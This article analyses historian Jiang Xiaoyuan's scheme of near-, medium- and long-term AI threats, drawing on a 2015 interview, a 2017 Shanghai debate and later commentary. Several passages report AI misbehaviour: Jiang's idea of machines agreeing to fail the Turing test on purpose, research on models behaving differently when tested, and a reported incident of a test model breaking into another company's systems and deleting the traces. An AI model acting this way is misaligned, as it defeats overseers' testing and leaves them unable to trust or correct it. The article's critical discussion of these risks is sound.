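# Jiang Xiaoyuan's near, medium and long-term threats from artificial intelligence

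## Who Jiang Xiaoyuan is and where the scheme appeared

Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原) is a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who has warned the Chinese public about artificial intelligence since at least 2015. The scheme attributed to him sorts the dangers of AI by when they would arrive. The near-term threats are mass unemployment and the military use of AI. The medium-term threat is that AI escapes human control or turns against people. The long-term threat is that human life loses its meaning because machines do what people used to do.

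It is unclear where Jiang first set out all three parts together. The labels "near-term", "medium-term" and "long-term" do not appear in his April 2015 remarks to the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (文汇报) or in the public debate that the paper hosted in July 2017. Pieces of the scheme appear on both occasions, but in a different order, which matters because the order is the main point of the scheme. Some of the 2015 material is also in a reporter's words rather than Jiang's.

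### A historian who reads science fiction

Jiang's academic field is far from computing. In *耶穌會士與哥白尼學說在華的傳播* (The Jesuits and the Spread of Copernican Theory in China), he responded to the charge that the missionaries who brought European astronomy to the late Ming court kept Copernicus's theory out of China. According to the charge, this was why a Chinese scholar of the early nineteenth century was still wavering between an Earth-centred and a Sun-centred system. Jiang replied that the missionaries had a scientific reason to teach Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles the Earth, because it was more accurate than Copernicus's at the time. He also distinguished the missionaries' motive, which was to win converts, from the effect of their work.

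Jiang (2012) expressed a similar thought in the title of a book review, *善可有恶果，恶可有善因* ("Good can have evil results, evil can have good causes"). In the review, Jiang praised a novel by the science fiction writer Wang Jinkang in which God turns out to be an extraterrestrial. Jiang used the plot to discuss why people have never found another civilisation, and the suggestion that a more advanced one keeps the Earth as a kind of zoo.

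Science fiction connects his work to AI. With Mu Yunqiu, a fellow researcher, he studied and translated the stories printed in the journal *Nature*. While reading for the project, they came across an article by Eugene Garfield promoting the impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles, and decided to look into it further. In a lecture on the results, *我们不能再跪拜影响因子了* (We Can No Longer Kneel to the Impact Factor), Jiang (2017) described *Nature*'s standing in China as a myth built by good marketing. He said that a decade earlier, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and some universities had paid 250,000 to 300,000 yuan for a single paper in the journal.

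His complaint about deference to science extends to technology in general. In Wenhui Bao's *人工智能* (2017), the newspaper's transcript of the July debate, he argued that people used to see science and technology as boundlessly good, but now also have to consider the dangers and stop some technologies at the source. He accepted the label "technology pessimist".

His position on AI is less absolute than the label suggests. His book 今天让科学做什么 (roughly, What Should We Have Science Do Today) divides science and technology into four types. He described two of them at the debate: contested work that nobody needs to do, and contested work that people currently have no choice but to do. He put AI in the second group, arguing that others will build it anyway. So although he wants some technologies stopped at the source, in 2017 he did not ask China to stop developing AI.

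He is also sceptical about how much truth science can deliver. When the neuroscientist on the panel argued that philosophy loses ground on any subject that can be studied by experiment, Jiang replied that Stephen Hawking had handed whole fields back to the philosophers in *The Grand Design*, because science gives people several pictures of the outside world and no final one (Wenhui Bao, 2017, second part of the transcript). This reading is generous, since the book's first chapter declares philosophy dead, but the book does include the view that several models can be equally valid.

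### The remarks of 2015

Liu Liyuan of Wenhui Bao quoted Jiang at length in an article of 17 April 2015 on whether AI would be humanity's "Terminator". Later that year, the journal *Science and Technology Review* (科技导报) reprinted it in its special issue for the World Robot Conference under a milder title, *智能机器人会超越人类吗* (Will Intelligent Robots Surpass Humans?). Liu (2015) began with the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that computer intelligence will overtake people in 2045, then turned to Jiang for what would happen around that time.

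Weak AI handles a particular kind of task, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Strong AI, as Chinese writers use the phrase, equals human intelligence in general, and some of them take it to include consciousness. Superhuman AI exceeds human intelligence. Jiang thought getting from weak to strong AI might take decades. He expected the step from strong to superhuman AI to be much faster, citing one forecast of two years and giving thirty as the longest anybody had proposed. Thirty years does not fit well with his claim that everyone expects this step to be very fast. He said that if people lose control of AI, they will lose it at the strong stage, and the loss will be complete at the superhuman stage. Loss of control (失控) means that an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. In a rebellion, which is the stronger case, the system pursues its own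 aims against people.

Jiang used the film *Lucy* to illustrate the passage from strong to superhuman AI. The heroine's mental powers multiply until she surpasses ordinary humans, and Jiang used her development to show how knowledge grows very quickly past a certain boundary. The film illustrates the idea well enough, but it is about a human brain and gives no reason to think that machines would follow the same curve.

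Jiang and Mu had just finished translating an anthology of the *Nature* stories, ten or so of which dealt with AI. Liu reported that most of those had absurd endings and an undertone of unease, and concluded that worry about AI did not seem groundless. But Jiang had said that Western science fiction writers and frontier researchers seem to have an unwritten rule that fiction exists to question the research and imagine the bad futures it might bring. If so, the stories would be gloomy whether or not the danger was real, which makes them poor evidence of what AI will do, though good evidence of what people close to science were willing to imagine.

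Jiang had arguments that did not depend on fiction. He rejected the claim that a machine which imitates humans can never surpass them, arguing that no theorem proves a created thing cannot outdo its creator, and that clever children outdo their parents all the time. This removes an objection but does not show that machines will surpass people, and he did not claim that it did. He granted that AI was still far from human level, but said that nobody can know in advance when a technical breakthrough will come, and that it might come soon.

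His most concrete case was a chess program on his own computer that kept learning from strong players' games on the internet, until he was winning fewer than one game in five. Then he found an old line of play from the Ming dynasty that the online databases did not contain, and his share of wins rose to 70%. A programmer could presumably add a rule telling the program to learn from an opponent after repeated losses. Jiang wanted to know whether the program could ever produce such a rule by itself. If it did, he would count that as autonomous learning and find it frightening, though he admitted that there was hardly any evidence of it yet. The anecdote itself shows a weakness, since the program lost for lack of data, and Jiang's worry rests entirely on the hypothetical case in which it produces the rule by itself.

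He was more definite about the internet. Isaac Asimov had written that a robot's intelligence has a hard limit, because only so much computer fits inside a human-sized body. Jiang said that a robot with a network connection has no such limit, and that an AI that ran on the network would not need a body, because it could order parts and have them assembled. He had also imagined that machines planning a revolt would agree to fail the Turing test, so as not to alarm anyone. A machine passes this test if a questioner cannot tell its written answers from a person's.

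The same article contains a list of three worries that looks very much like the later scheme. Liu wrote it in the reporter's own voice and did not credit it to Jiang. The first worry is misuse of the technology and harm from its defects. The second, which Liu called philosophical, is that people hand every decision to computers, stop being in charge, and lose the meaning of life (生活的意义). The third, which Liu called the most frightening, is that AI goes bad and, driven by its own consciousness, harms people. Liu gave no dates for any of them.

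### AlphaGo and the debate of July 2017

Between the interview and the debate, AI became a common topic of conversation in China, mainly because of AlphaGo, Google's program for playing the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol. An online version called Master beat a series of Chinese and Korean professionals in January 2017, and in May AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, China's best player, by three games to none in the town of Wuzhen. A month later a program from Chengdu took the mathematics paper of the national university entrance examination and scored 105.

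Zhu (2017), in *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* (Does AI Threaten Humanity? Two Poles of Opinion), put Hawking and Elon Musk at one end of the debate and Chinese AI researchers such as Deng Zhidong of Tsinghua University at the other. In July 2017 Musk called AI the greatest threat facing human civilisation. Deng had said in 2016 that AlphaGo's success was a breakthrough in weak AI for one narrow application, and that strong AI was still very far off. Kai-Fu Lee, a prominent technology investor in Beijing, wrote in *The New York Times* in June 2017 that the real threats were economic imbalance and a shift in global power.

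The Wenhui debate took place in Shanghai on 8 July 2017, in the middle of this. It was the 112th session of the newspaper's public lecture series and the last in a run on "four unknown territories": space, the polar regions, the deep sea and the network. More than 300 people came. Wei Hui, a professor of computer science at Fudan University, opened with a lecture on the state of AI twenty years after the chess computer Deep Blue, much of it about what the programs could not do. Wei then joined a round table with Lin Longnian, who studies the brain at East China Normal University; Yu Hai, a Fudan sociologist, who put most of the questions; and Jiang, who attended as dean of his university's institute for the history of science. The four argued about jobs, weapons, consciousness and whether research can be stopped. Wenhui Bao printed the proceedings on 18 and 19 July and billed the debate as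 a clash between two humanists, Jiang and Yu, and two natural scientists.

During the debate, Yu told the audience that Jiang had once said humanity is playing with its two most dangerous fires (两把最危险的火), biotechnology and AI. The wording is Yu's report, but the idea is Jiang's, because two years earlier he had told Liu that AI and bioengineering were the two most dangerous things people were doing. Neither version ranks one danger above the other or has anything to do with time.

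### What sorting by time does

Jiang gave his own sequence at the debate, which is the third ordering to compare. He said widespread unemployment would inevitably make human society unstable beyond repair, and in the end AI might even destroy humanity.

| | First | Second | Third | What sets the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, 2015 | Misuse and technical defects | Dependence on machines, loss of meaning | AI turns on people | The most frightening comes last |
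| Jiang at the Wenhui debate, 2017 | Mass unemployment | Irreversible instability | AI destroys humanity | Each step leads to the next |
| The three-part scheme | Unemployment and military use | Loss of control or rebellion | Loss of meaning | Time of arrival |

Of the three, only the scheme orders threats purely by time. Its labels describe when a threat would come, not how bad or how likely it would be, so "long-term" does not mean "worst" and "near-term" does not mean "most probable". Unemployment could be close, nearly certain and still survivable, while a machine rebellion could be distant, improbable and fatal.

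Jiang's sentence from the debate supports an order in time that starts with unemployment, since causes come before their effects. He may also have thought some steps likelier than others, since he called the step from unemployment to instability inevitable but softened the step to destruction with "even". But the last event in his sentence is also the gravest, which is not the case in the scheme, and the sentence gives no reason to put the loss of meaning last. When a personnel manager in the audience described a factory workshop that had gone from over 300 workers to 80, Jiang spoke of potential unemployment and people losing their worth together, as though both were already under way.

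The long-term threat, that people will find life meaningless, can only affect those who have survived the medium-term threat of an AI rebellion, either because they kept control of their machines or because losing control was not fatal.

Jiang's remarks to Liu make it hard to put firm dates on the threats. If a breakthrough can come without warning, "medium-term" is a guess about when control might fail, and it could happen sooner. He added that people might not recognise the first signs of a machine acting on its own, and that by the time the signs were plain it could be too late. On that view, the expected date of a threat is a poor guide to when to act on it, and people may need to make decisions about a later danger before a nearer one.

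## Unemployment and military use

Jiang made his whole case on unemployment in three sentences at the Wenhui debate. Yu Hai had been telling the audience about years of hard work on English, which seemed to matter less now that AI could translate quickly and accurately, and asked whether foreign languages were finished as a profession. Jiang replied with an argument about jobs of every kind. In steps, it goes like this:

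1. AI experts say that a new technology destroys old jobs but creates some new ones.
2. They also say that AI will be able to take over more than 90% of jobs.
3. The new jobs fall within that 90%.
4. New jobs therefore cannot make up for the lost ones, and unemployment becomes widespread.
5. Widespread unemployment inevitably makes society unstable, and the instability is irreversible.

Jiang put the third step as a question, asking whether the 90% included the new jobs, and left the fourth for the audience to work out. His argument works against experts who promise both near-total automation and plenty of new jobs, but he did not name one. Wei Hui, the computer scientist on the panel, had not made both claims. In the lecture that opened the event, which Wenhui Bao printed on 19 July, Wei cited a forecast by Hawking that machines would take over half of some 750 occupations within twenty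 years. Wei doubted that even this would happen soon, because people badly underestimate how complicated the work of a secretary or a taxi driver is.

### What the argument assumes about new jobs

Much depends on the third step, as an example with invented numbers (not Jiang's) illustrates. Suppose there are 100 jobs and AI takes 90 of them. If AI cannot do the new jobs, employers need to create 90 to replace those lost. If AI also takes 90% of the new jobs, only one in ten is left for people, so employers have to create 900. In general, if AI takes a share *a* of the old jobs and a share *b* of the new ones, the number needed is 100*a*/(1 − *b*). If *a* stays at 90% but *b* is 45%, the number needed falls from 900 to about 164.

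Whether the new jobs belong in the 90% depends on what the 90% is a percentage of. If it is a forecast about the occupations that exist today, it doesn't cover jobs that nobody has invented yet, and an expert can hold both claims without contradiction. If it means that AI will be able to do nine-tenths of whatever people do for pay, it covers new jobs too, and Jiang is right. The programs Wei described in 2017 each solved one kind of problem, which suited the first reading. The second has become easier to believe now that one kind of system writes text and software, analyses data and helps with medical diagnosis and legal advice. Pan (2026), in *AI带来的最大风险，200位AI专家及经济学家联名警告* (The Greatest Risk from AI: 200 Experts and Economists Warn), gave this range as the reason this wave of automation reaches white-collar work.

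Even on the second reading, new jobs are not a random sample of all jobs, because employers create posts for people when a machine cannot do the work or would cost more. Wei's lecture mentioned that Facebook, which already had 4,500 people screening uploaded videos by hand, was hiring 3,000 more. Wei used this to show the limits of big data, but it also shows a technology company creating thousands of jobs because its software was not good enough. Jiang could reply that such jobs last only until the software improves.

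Some work might stay human for reasons other than ability. 虎嗅网's *面对 AI，人类手里还有「什么牌」？* (2026) (Facing AI, What Cards Do Humans Still Hold?), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports a discussion between the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell. Some jobs survive because the law or a licence requires a person who can take the blame. The article treats this as temporary, since the rules will change once machines are far more efficient. Others survive because customers want a human being, as at a wedding, a live ballet or a counselling session. This second group contains the best candidates for jobs outside the 90%, though it is unclear how many people they could employ.

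The argument also infers what employers will have AI do from what it could do. In *AI替代人类，还有多长的路要走？* (How Far Is AI from Replacing Humans?), the policy commentator Yang Haiyan (2026) lists technical, organisational and institutional obstacles to replacing humans and concludes that fear of replacement has come well before replacement itself. With the invented numbers, if employers automate only half of what they could, so that AI takes 45% of old and new jobs alike, they need to create about 82 new jobs instead of 900.

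Economists add that machines can raise the demand for workers. In *AI不是泡沫，就业也无大忧* (AI Is Not a Bubble, and Jobs Are No Great Worry), Peng (2026) gives the example of a factory where one worker can look after two machines, so going from two machines to four requires a second worker. Cheaper production also leaves people with more to spend, and the extra demand can create jobs even if each product takes less labour. Peng, former head of the research institute of the investment bank CICC, presents these effects alongside replacement and leaves open which is larger. The factory example no longer holds once the machines can look after themselves, which is roughly what the 90% figure implies.

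### The Hangzhou workshop

Si Lu, the personnel manager whose workshop had shrunk from over 300 workers to 80, worked for a power equipment maker. The company's solar-panel plant in Hangzhou had become more efficient after bringing in robotic arms to monitor products. The company wanted the remaining workers to program, read the machines' data and adjust the process. But Si found that they were less careful than workers twenty or thirty years earlier and often made mistakes and missed defects. Si had mixed feelings about where these changes were leading.

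Wei answered that many factories could not find enough workers. Migrant labourers went home every Spring Festival, leaving plants short-staffed, and factories in places such as Wenzhou, in Zhejiang province, urgently wanted machines to fill the gap. Wei called the change a general trend and the losses growing pains that industry might have to bear. This is a fair reply to part of Jiang's argument, because a robot that fills a vacancy puts nobody out of work. It does not obviously apply to Si's workshop, which ended up with at least 220 fewer workers, though Si did not say where they went.

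Jiang took the story to mean that people might lose their worth as well as their jobs. He asked whether existing institutions and morals could cope with a society in which most people did not work. He thought these people might spend their endless free time building up discontent until it endangered social stability, though others expect them to live more comfortably or do creative things.

This is the only mechanism Jiang offered for the last step of the jobs argument, and only as a possibility. In the round table he had called the instability inevitable. He also urged people to prepare early, which makes sense only if preparation can help. The claim that instability is possible is easier to defend. In *怎样看待AI就业冲击?* (How Should We View AI's Shock to Jobs?), Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, expects unprecedented effects on labour markets but considers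 panic unwarranted as long as people keep control of AI and have a strong welfare system. He would therefore accept most of Jiang's premise about jobs, but not the conclusion Jiang draws from it. Much also depends on who owns the machines, as the philosopher Yuan Wei stresses in tracing AI's risks to the mode of production.

Jiang said that China led the world in using industrial robots, and that local officials who simply encouraged this before society was ready were creating future problems. He proposed that local governments consider robots that improved production technology, but not encourage those that only cut costs, let alone adopt policies to promote them, because the governments might lose more than they gained.

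The proposal is modest, since a company could still buy the robot with its own money. But the two kinds of robot are hard to tell apart. A robot arm that inspects solar panels saves wages and may also catch the defects that Si's workers were missing. And if Peng is right about demand, cutting costs is also one way automation creates jobs.

Chinese arbitrators have since addressed the problem in disputes over dismissals. ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* describes a Beijing case in which the arbitration authority found that adopting AI does not by itself justify a layoff. Employers should first consider changing the contract, retraining the worker or finding them another post. Companies can often avoid such rules by not replacing people who leave, or by using short contracts and agency labour. Jiang's advice would at least apply earlier, when a local government decides what to subsidise.

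Hu Xijin, a prominent commentator and former newspaper editor, wants to go further than either. His *AI很快取代大部分工作岗位？* (2026) (Will AI Soon Replace Most Jobs?) proposed keeping some industries and occupations as protected zones and taxing AI companies more heavily when they outcompete human labour. In November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *胡锡进：防止AI变成“人类之癌”，保护工作岗位刻不容缓* (2026) (Hu Xijin: Keep AI from Becoming a "Human Cancer"), Hu warned against the fantasy that AI will "naturally" create large numbers of new jobs as earlier technologies did. This is close to the point Jiang made nine years earlier, but without Jiang's 90% figure.

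### Employment since 2025

Cai (2026), in *防止出现人工智能的“经济奇点”* (Preventing an AI "Economic Singularity"), found no marked AI shock to employment in China so far. Cai roughly estimated jobs destroyed as the gap between the number of new urban jobs each year and the net increase in urban employment. Over the past decade or so, job creation has held steady while destruction has gradually grown, so the net increase has shrunk. This is a mild form of the pattern Jiang's argument would predict, with new jobs still appearing but replacing a smaller share of those lost. However, Cai attributed the trend to changes in the structure of industry as well as automation, and AI is only one part of automation.

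Jiang was talking about factory robots in 2017, but white-collar jobs may be more at risk than the ones he had in mind. Caixin Global's *The AI Job Shock Is Coming* (2026) reports research on 1.25 million Chinese job postings over seven years, which found that white-collar jobs such as accounting and programming were more exposed to AI than manual work. Exposure measures what AI could do, so these figures have the same limitation as the 90% figure.

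Total employment may also be a poor measure of the threat. In *人工智能的就业效应及其应对策略* (The Employment Effects of AI and How to Respond), Yao Wei and Jiang Qian (2025) expect the job market to polarise, with mid-level office jobs shrinking and insecure work spreading while total employment stays fairly stable. They think low-skill unemployment will grow if policy doesn't change. If they are right, a country could avoid mass unemployment and still have many discontented people, as Jiang Xiaoyuan feared, though these people would be employed.

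Forecasts are more pessimistic than the data. The Stimson Center's *AI and Jobs* quotes a prediction by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. In August 2026, Pan reported that more than 200 economists and AI experts, including 16 Nobel laureates in economics, had called large-scale job loss a real risk that governments must prepare for. Amodei's figure is far below Jiang's 90%, but 20% unemployment would still be severe by modern standards, so Jiang could be right about instability even if his percentage is much too high.

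### Military AI and the atomic bomb

At the debate, Jiang spoke more about why countries build AI weapons than about what the weapons would do to people. The subject came up because he had said that technology's harms were growing out of proportion to its benefits, and that people should therefore stop some technologies at the source. The neuroscientist Lin Longnian objected that if China stopped developing AI, American and British scientists would only speed up. Lin said that a country whose science stands still ends up backward and beaten, as China was a century ago, or else destroyed.

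Jiang agreed that others would develop military AI if China did not, and compared the situation to the atomic bomb. Einstein's letter warning President Roosevelt that Nazi Germany was working on such a weapon helped start the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build one. Late in life, Einstein signed a declaration against nuclear weapons. Jiang thought Einstein had come to see that the bomb was evil in itself and that he had supported it only because he had to.

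This is why he classed AI, using the categories in his book 今天让科学做什么, as a disputed technology that people now have no choice but to pursue, rather than a disputed and unnecessary one. He said that the Americans were keenest on AI for military purposes, and that if China developed it too, it should do so in the spirit of 两弹一星 ("two bombs, one satellite"), the Mao-era programme that gave China nuclear weapons, missiles and its first satellite. He did not explain that spirit. Given the Einstein example, it presumably means building a weapon reluctantly because a rival has it. It could also include restraint, since China promised on the day of its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use the bomb first.

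The history supports the argument less than Jiang suggested. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing had he known this. The claim that "others will build it" can be false. Several countries are undoubtedly developing AI, but a government could easily be as wrong about a rival's progress on a particular weapon as Einstein was about the German bomb.

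Jiang can formally accept Lin's objection and still want to stop some technologies at the source, because he said "some" and can reserve prevention for the disputed and unnecessary class. But at the same debate he applied the argument for prevention to AI, comparing it to a tiger cub and saying that people should think through the dangers before deciding whether to raise it. Lin's objection also applies to any dangerous technology that gives a country an advantage over its rivals. If it is enough to move AI into the class that people must pursue, it moves most weapons there as well, and prevention then applies mainly to technologies that few governments badly want.

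The Einstein example suggests a different policy of building now and negotiating limits later. Jiang's word "now" (现在) leaves room for this, because countries might no longer have to pursue a technology if they all agreed to stop. Yu and Wei both mentioned cloning as a field where law or ethics had already set limits, so rivalry does not always prevent them. AI has so far been harder to limit. According to an essay published by the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University (CISS, 2025), experts and officials agree on the risks at one conference after another, then go back to fierce competition as soon as the panels end. In a later, more hopeful report on AI in China and the United States, including its military applications, CISS noted that the two countries had announced the resumption of their government talks on AI.

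Developers can also refuse particular uses without giving up the technology. Anthropic, for example, refused to let its model Claude run fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Tianjiao Jiang's *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Fudan University, March 2026) reports that the US government then told the relevant agencies to phase out the company's products. Lin had warned about what happens to a country that holds back, but in this case a company lost government business for refusing two uses.

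## Loss of control and the loss of life's meaning

Jiang's main argument about loss of control compares AI to a tiger cub. It grew out of an exchange about driverless cars with Wei Hui, the computer scientist on the 2017 panel. Wei had noted on a slide that courts cannot convict anyone when such a car causes an accident, and Jiang asked what Wei could do about dangers like this. Wei answered that researchers still had a shallow understanding of them, and so would keep developing the technology. When Jiang asked whether Wei saw a problem with that, Wei said yes and gave an example.

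A driverless car must detect whether the traffic light ahead is red or green, but its camera can confuse the light with other red and green things in the street. One solution is to give every junction an internet address, so that the car can use its GPS position to look up the light online. Wei said that this sounds perfect in theory, but anyone who hacked the site could change the signal and cause a crash. A designer who sees an untried method will want to try it despite such risks.

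According to Wenhui Bao's transcript, Jiang called this a vivid answer and returned to the idiom 养虎为患 ("to raise a tiger and suffer for it"), which he had used to describe the harm AI could do. He said some people always trust to luck because the tiger is still small and a long way from eating anyone. He thought it more reasonable to consider the dangers first and then decide whether to raise it. The unstated premise is that the decision becomes harder to reverse as the tiger grows.

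Wei replied that as long as a risk is small or still controllable, researchers think more about the technical challenge and feasibility. The reply is honest, but it describes the habit Jiang was criticising without defending it.

A better defence would be that nobody can think through the dangers of a technology that does not exist yet. Liang Zheng, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua University, described this problem to Wenhui Bao (2023) as the Collingridge dilemma. Regulators cannot foresee a technology's effects before it appears, and by the time it has appeared, it is often too late or too expensive to act. Liang said people have escaped the dilemma many times by adjusting as they went. Carmakers fitted brakes before cars went on mass sale and kept improving safety long afterwards, adding features such as airbags. But Liang admitted that AI was moving much faster than earlier technologies.

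The car is a good precedent only if AI's early failures are small enough to learn from. Societies survive car crashes and build safer cars, but Jiang worried about a failure that people could not correct afterwards. Wei's traffic-light example also weakens the appeal to ignorance, because the designers could see the danger before they built anything.

The tiger comparison assumes part of what Jiang needs to show, because everybody knows what a tiger cub grows into, but people disagree about what AI will become. He could use a weaker version that leaves this open. Someone who cannot tell whether a cub is a tiger or a house cat still has reason to find out before it grows up, if they will not be able to get rid of it later. This version supports caution and safety research more than a refusal to build AI. It also fits better with his view that other countries would develop AI whatever China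 did, because a country that refused to build AI could still be threatened by AI built elsewhere.

Zeng Yi, an AI professor at Renmin University, also told the World Peace Forum in Beijing in July 2026 that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI, the news site Guancha reported. Zeng said the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction has always existed.

### Lin Longnian's even odds

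Lin Longnian, the neuroscientist on the panel, argued that the people who use science, not the scientists, cause its harms, and that fear does nothing for a nation's survival. Blaming the users works for a bomb or a hacked traffic light, but it works badly for loss of control, where the system does something neither its makers nor its users wanted.

Lin did not deny that such a thing could happen. When the sociologist Yu Hai said that an AI that wiped out humanity would violate the highest principle, existence, Lin replied that this outcome was not certain, and that either we would destroy AIs or they would destroy us, with a 50% chance of each. Jiang asked why, in that case, anyone should build them now.

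Lin gave no basis for the figure, which may have been a way of saying that nobody knows. Taken literally, it would be a very strong argument for Jiang's side. It is also hard to reconcile with Lin's answer to a reporter in the audience, printed in the second part of the transcript, that humanity was unlikely to wipe itself out because past extinctions came from the environment and no species had caused its own. That record is not very reassuring about AI anyway, because a newly arrived species can wipe out another, as happened to the dodo.

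The figure also leaves out coexistence. In *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会* (From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society), the philosophers Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun use evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that humans and intelligent machines could form a harmonious society. If they are right, mutual destruction is not the only possible outcome, but that doesn't show how likely peace would be.

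### A legal limit and a deliberately failed test

Wei did propose one limit, based on cloning law. Researchers who model computers on the brain had gone from imitating calculation to imitating reasoning and memory, and Wei thought they might have to hold back when they reached consciousness. To explain why, Wei described two films. In *I, Robot*, the heroes try to save a robot that its manufacturer wants to destroy because it has become self-aware and dreams. In *A.I.*, as Wei retold it, a couple replace their lost son with a robot boy who never ages. He outlives them and longs for them so much that he sinks himself in the sea.

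These are odd examples for a debate about danger to people, since the conscious machine in both films is a victim. They give a reason not to create beings that can suffer. In *I, Robot*, a central computer concludes that it must rule humanity to protect it, and the dreaming robot helps to stop it. This plot shows that whether a machine is conscious and whether it is dangerous are separate questions, though films are weak evidence, and the philosopher Xu Yingjin blames them for needless panic about AI.

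Jiang answered Wei's proposal by repeating his 2015 idea that hostile AIs could agree to fail the Turing test on purpose. This is a problem for any limit that relies on testing, because a pass shows that a machine has an ability, but a failure can mean that it lacks the ability or is hiding it. In the lecture, Wei had argued that progress was slow because programs in 2017 still struggled with the test, which Turing expected them to pass by 2000. If Jiang is right, such failures are less reassuring evidence of slow progress.

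More failed tests cannot refute Jiang's suspicion that machines fail on purpose, because every failure fits it. Confirming it would require independent evidence, such as a machine doing outside the test what it had failed to do inside. The idea also assumes that the machine understands what the test is for, has an aim that detection would spoil, and keeps up the pretence everywhere else. In Jiang's version, several machines must also coordinate.

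Research in 2025 and 2026 found that AI models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it. This makes the first assumption realistic, but does not show that models have hostile aims or are conspiring. Few people would now use the Turing test to decide whether a system is dangerous, but the same difficulty affects any safety test that a model can recognise.

### Does the threat need consciousness?

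Wei's limit would prevent the medium-term threat only if a machine had to be conscious to be dangerous, as Yu thought. When an engineer asked about the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that inorganic beings will gradually replace organic ones, Yu replied that the prediction is void unless those beings are conscious, and that Harari accepted that machines so far had intelligence without consciousness. A program might predict what people like but could not understand why they love *Hamlet*.

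Even if that is true, a machine could escape control without understanding *Hamlet*. It only has to pursue something its makers did not intend, in a way they cannot stop. Even to rebel, it would need aims but not feelings. When an audience member asked about uploading minds into immortal robots, Lin said that a conscious robot set to keep its own body alive would do everything it could to survive. The goal alone explains this behaviour, so a robot with the same goal and no consciousness might do the same. A February 2026 commentary in China Daily similarly warned that a superintelligence's capabilities could magnify even a minor deviation from human values into a catastrophe.

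The science writer Fang Shimin (2026), in *人工智能的危险究竟会有多大？* (How Great Is the Danger of AI Really?), takes loss of control seriously, though Fang denies that current AI is truly intelligent and thinks anyone who expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity has seen too much science fiction. Fang's reason is that AI can now write programs, and companies want to use this ability to make models that improve themselves. A model that did this without human input would be evolving much as living things do, and might escape human control.

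Fang cited an incident from the summer of 2026 as evidence that people can already lose some control of AI. A model that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and deleted the traces of the break-in. OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. The model had acted against its makers' intentions, but Fang did not claim that they were unable to stop it, so this was not a full loss of control. Hugging Face's chief executive still thought that people exaggerated the danger.

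Wang Yanyu (2020), of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute for the History of Natural Sciences, drew a similar line earlier in *人工智能风险研究* (Research on AI Risk). Wang rejects the idea of an AI that awakens and seizes control, but thinks that one could form its own goals. Wang also doubts that present safeguards can contain the risks, since ethical rules do not constrain behaviour, companies fail to regulate themselves and researchers recognise no forbidden areas. The debate gave some support to this doubt. Moments after Wei proposed making consciousness off limits, Lin said that conscious robots would be a very important direction for research and that every country would surely invest heavily in them.

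Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, argued in June 2026 that self-evolving AI is feasible but not controllable. If so, the tiger argument applies best to self-improvement, because people could take that step and then be unable to undo it. A limit on self-improvement would address the danger more directly than a limit on consciousness, and would probably be easier to enforce. Engineers can at least look for a system that rewrites its own code, while Wei admitted that nobody can yet say how consciousness arises physically. Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun argue that machines could in principle be conscious, based on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does and not by what it is made of. If that is right, researchers who set out only to imitate more of the brain's functions might cross Wei's line without knowing it.

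### Why life could lose its meaning under an obedient AI

A rebellion would mean that people had lost control of AI, but the long-term threat could arise because AI does everything people ask of it. The British magazine Prospect asked whether people should want to live in a hyper-automated future even if the move to it caused no harm or disruption.

Jiang said little about the loss of life's meaning at the debate. He named "the loss of human worth" alongside unemployment without explaining it, and his only detailed argument concerned people merging with machines. The worry in Liu Liyuan's 2015 article is that people will leave every decision to computers, which is a separate concern from either of these. It helps to separate the loss of work, purpose and identity. Someone who retires happily has lost their work but not their purpose, while an employee who only carries out a program's instructions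 still has work but little say in what it is for.

Work gives people an income and the knowledge that others need them. The usual reply to Jiang is that free time lets people flourish. Liu Haijun (2021), a Marxist scholar at Tianjin Normal University, argues in *人工智能的文明作用及其发展悖论* (AI's Civilising Role and the Paradox of Its Development) that this depends on the form of ownership. AI increases free time by shortening working hours, but under private ownership the displaced workers become unemployed and eventually a "useless class" (无用阶级). Liu thinks public ownership would instead let everyone develop freely and fully.

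Jiang's chess games support the reply about free time. He kept playing his computer even when he seldom won, so its strength did not make the game pointless for him. But people play chess largely for its own sake, whereas they nurse patients or repair bridges mainly for the result. If a machine does such work better, a person who insists on doing it leaves somebody else worse off. Neither free time nor public ownership would replace the satisfaction of being useful. Public ownership changes who gets the income and the leisure, but it does not make anyone's help necessary.

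Liu Shanya (劉善雅), a bioethicist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, came closer to answering this in an October 2025 column, *人類能逃離存在危機嗎？* (Can Humanity Escape Its Existential Crisis?). Liu rejected the fear that human effort becomes meaningless once AI surpasses people in everything, and saw a chance to rethink what human existence is for. Liu proposed "contributive justice", under which everyone has a duty to take an active part in society. AI cannot bear moral responsibility, Liu argued, so a society that relied on it entirely would become ethically hollow and its public life would decline. This gives people a reason to contribute even if machines outperform them. The argument is stronger for voting or jury service than for nursing, where patients mostly want whoever is best at the job.

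### Keeping a say in decisions

Chinese writing in 2026 has focused more on who decides than on who works. In *别只问AI会不会毁灭人类* (Don't Just Ask Whether AI Will Destroy Humanity), an essay on 凤凰网, the pseudonymous writer Guanchao argues against basing human worth on whatever AI cannot do yet. People used to reassure themselves that machines calculate while humans feel and create, but Guanchao compares any such position to a house on quicksand, because each advance in AI leaves people with less to base their worth on.

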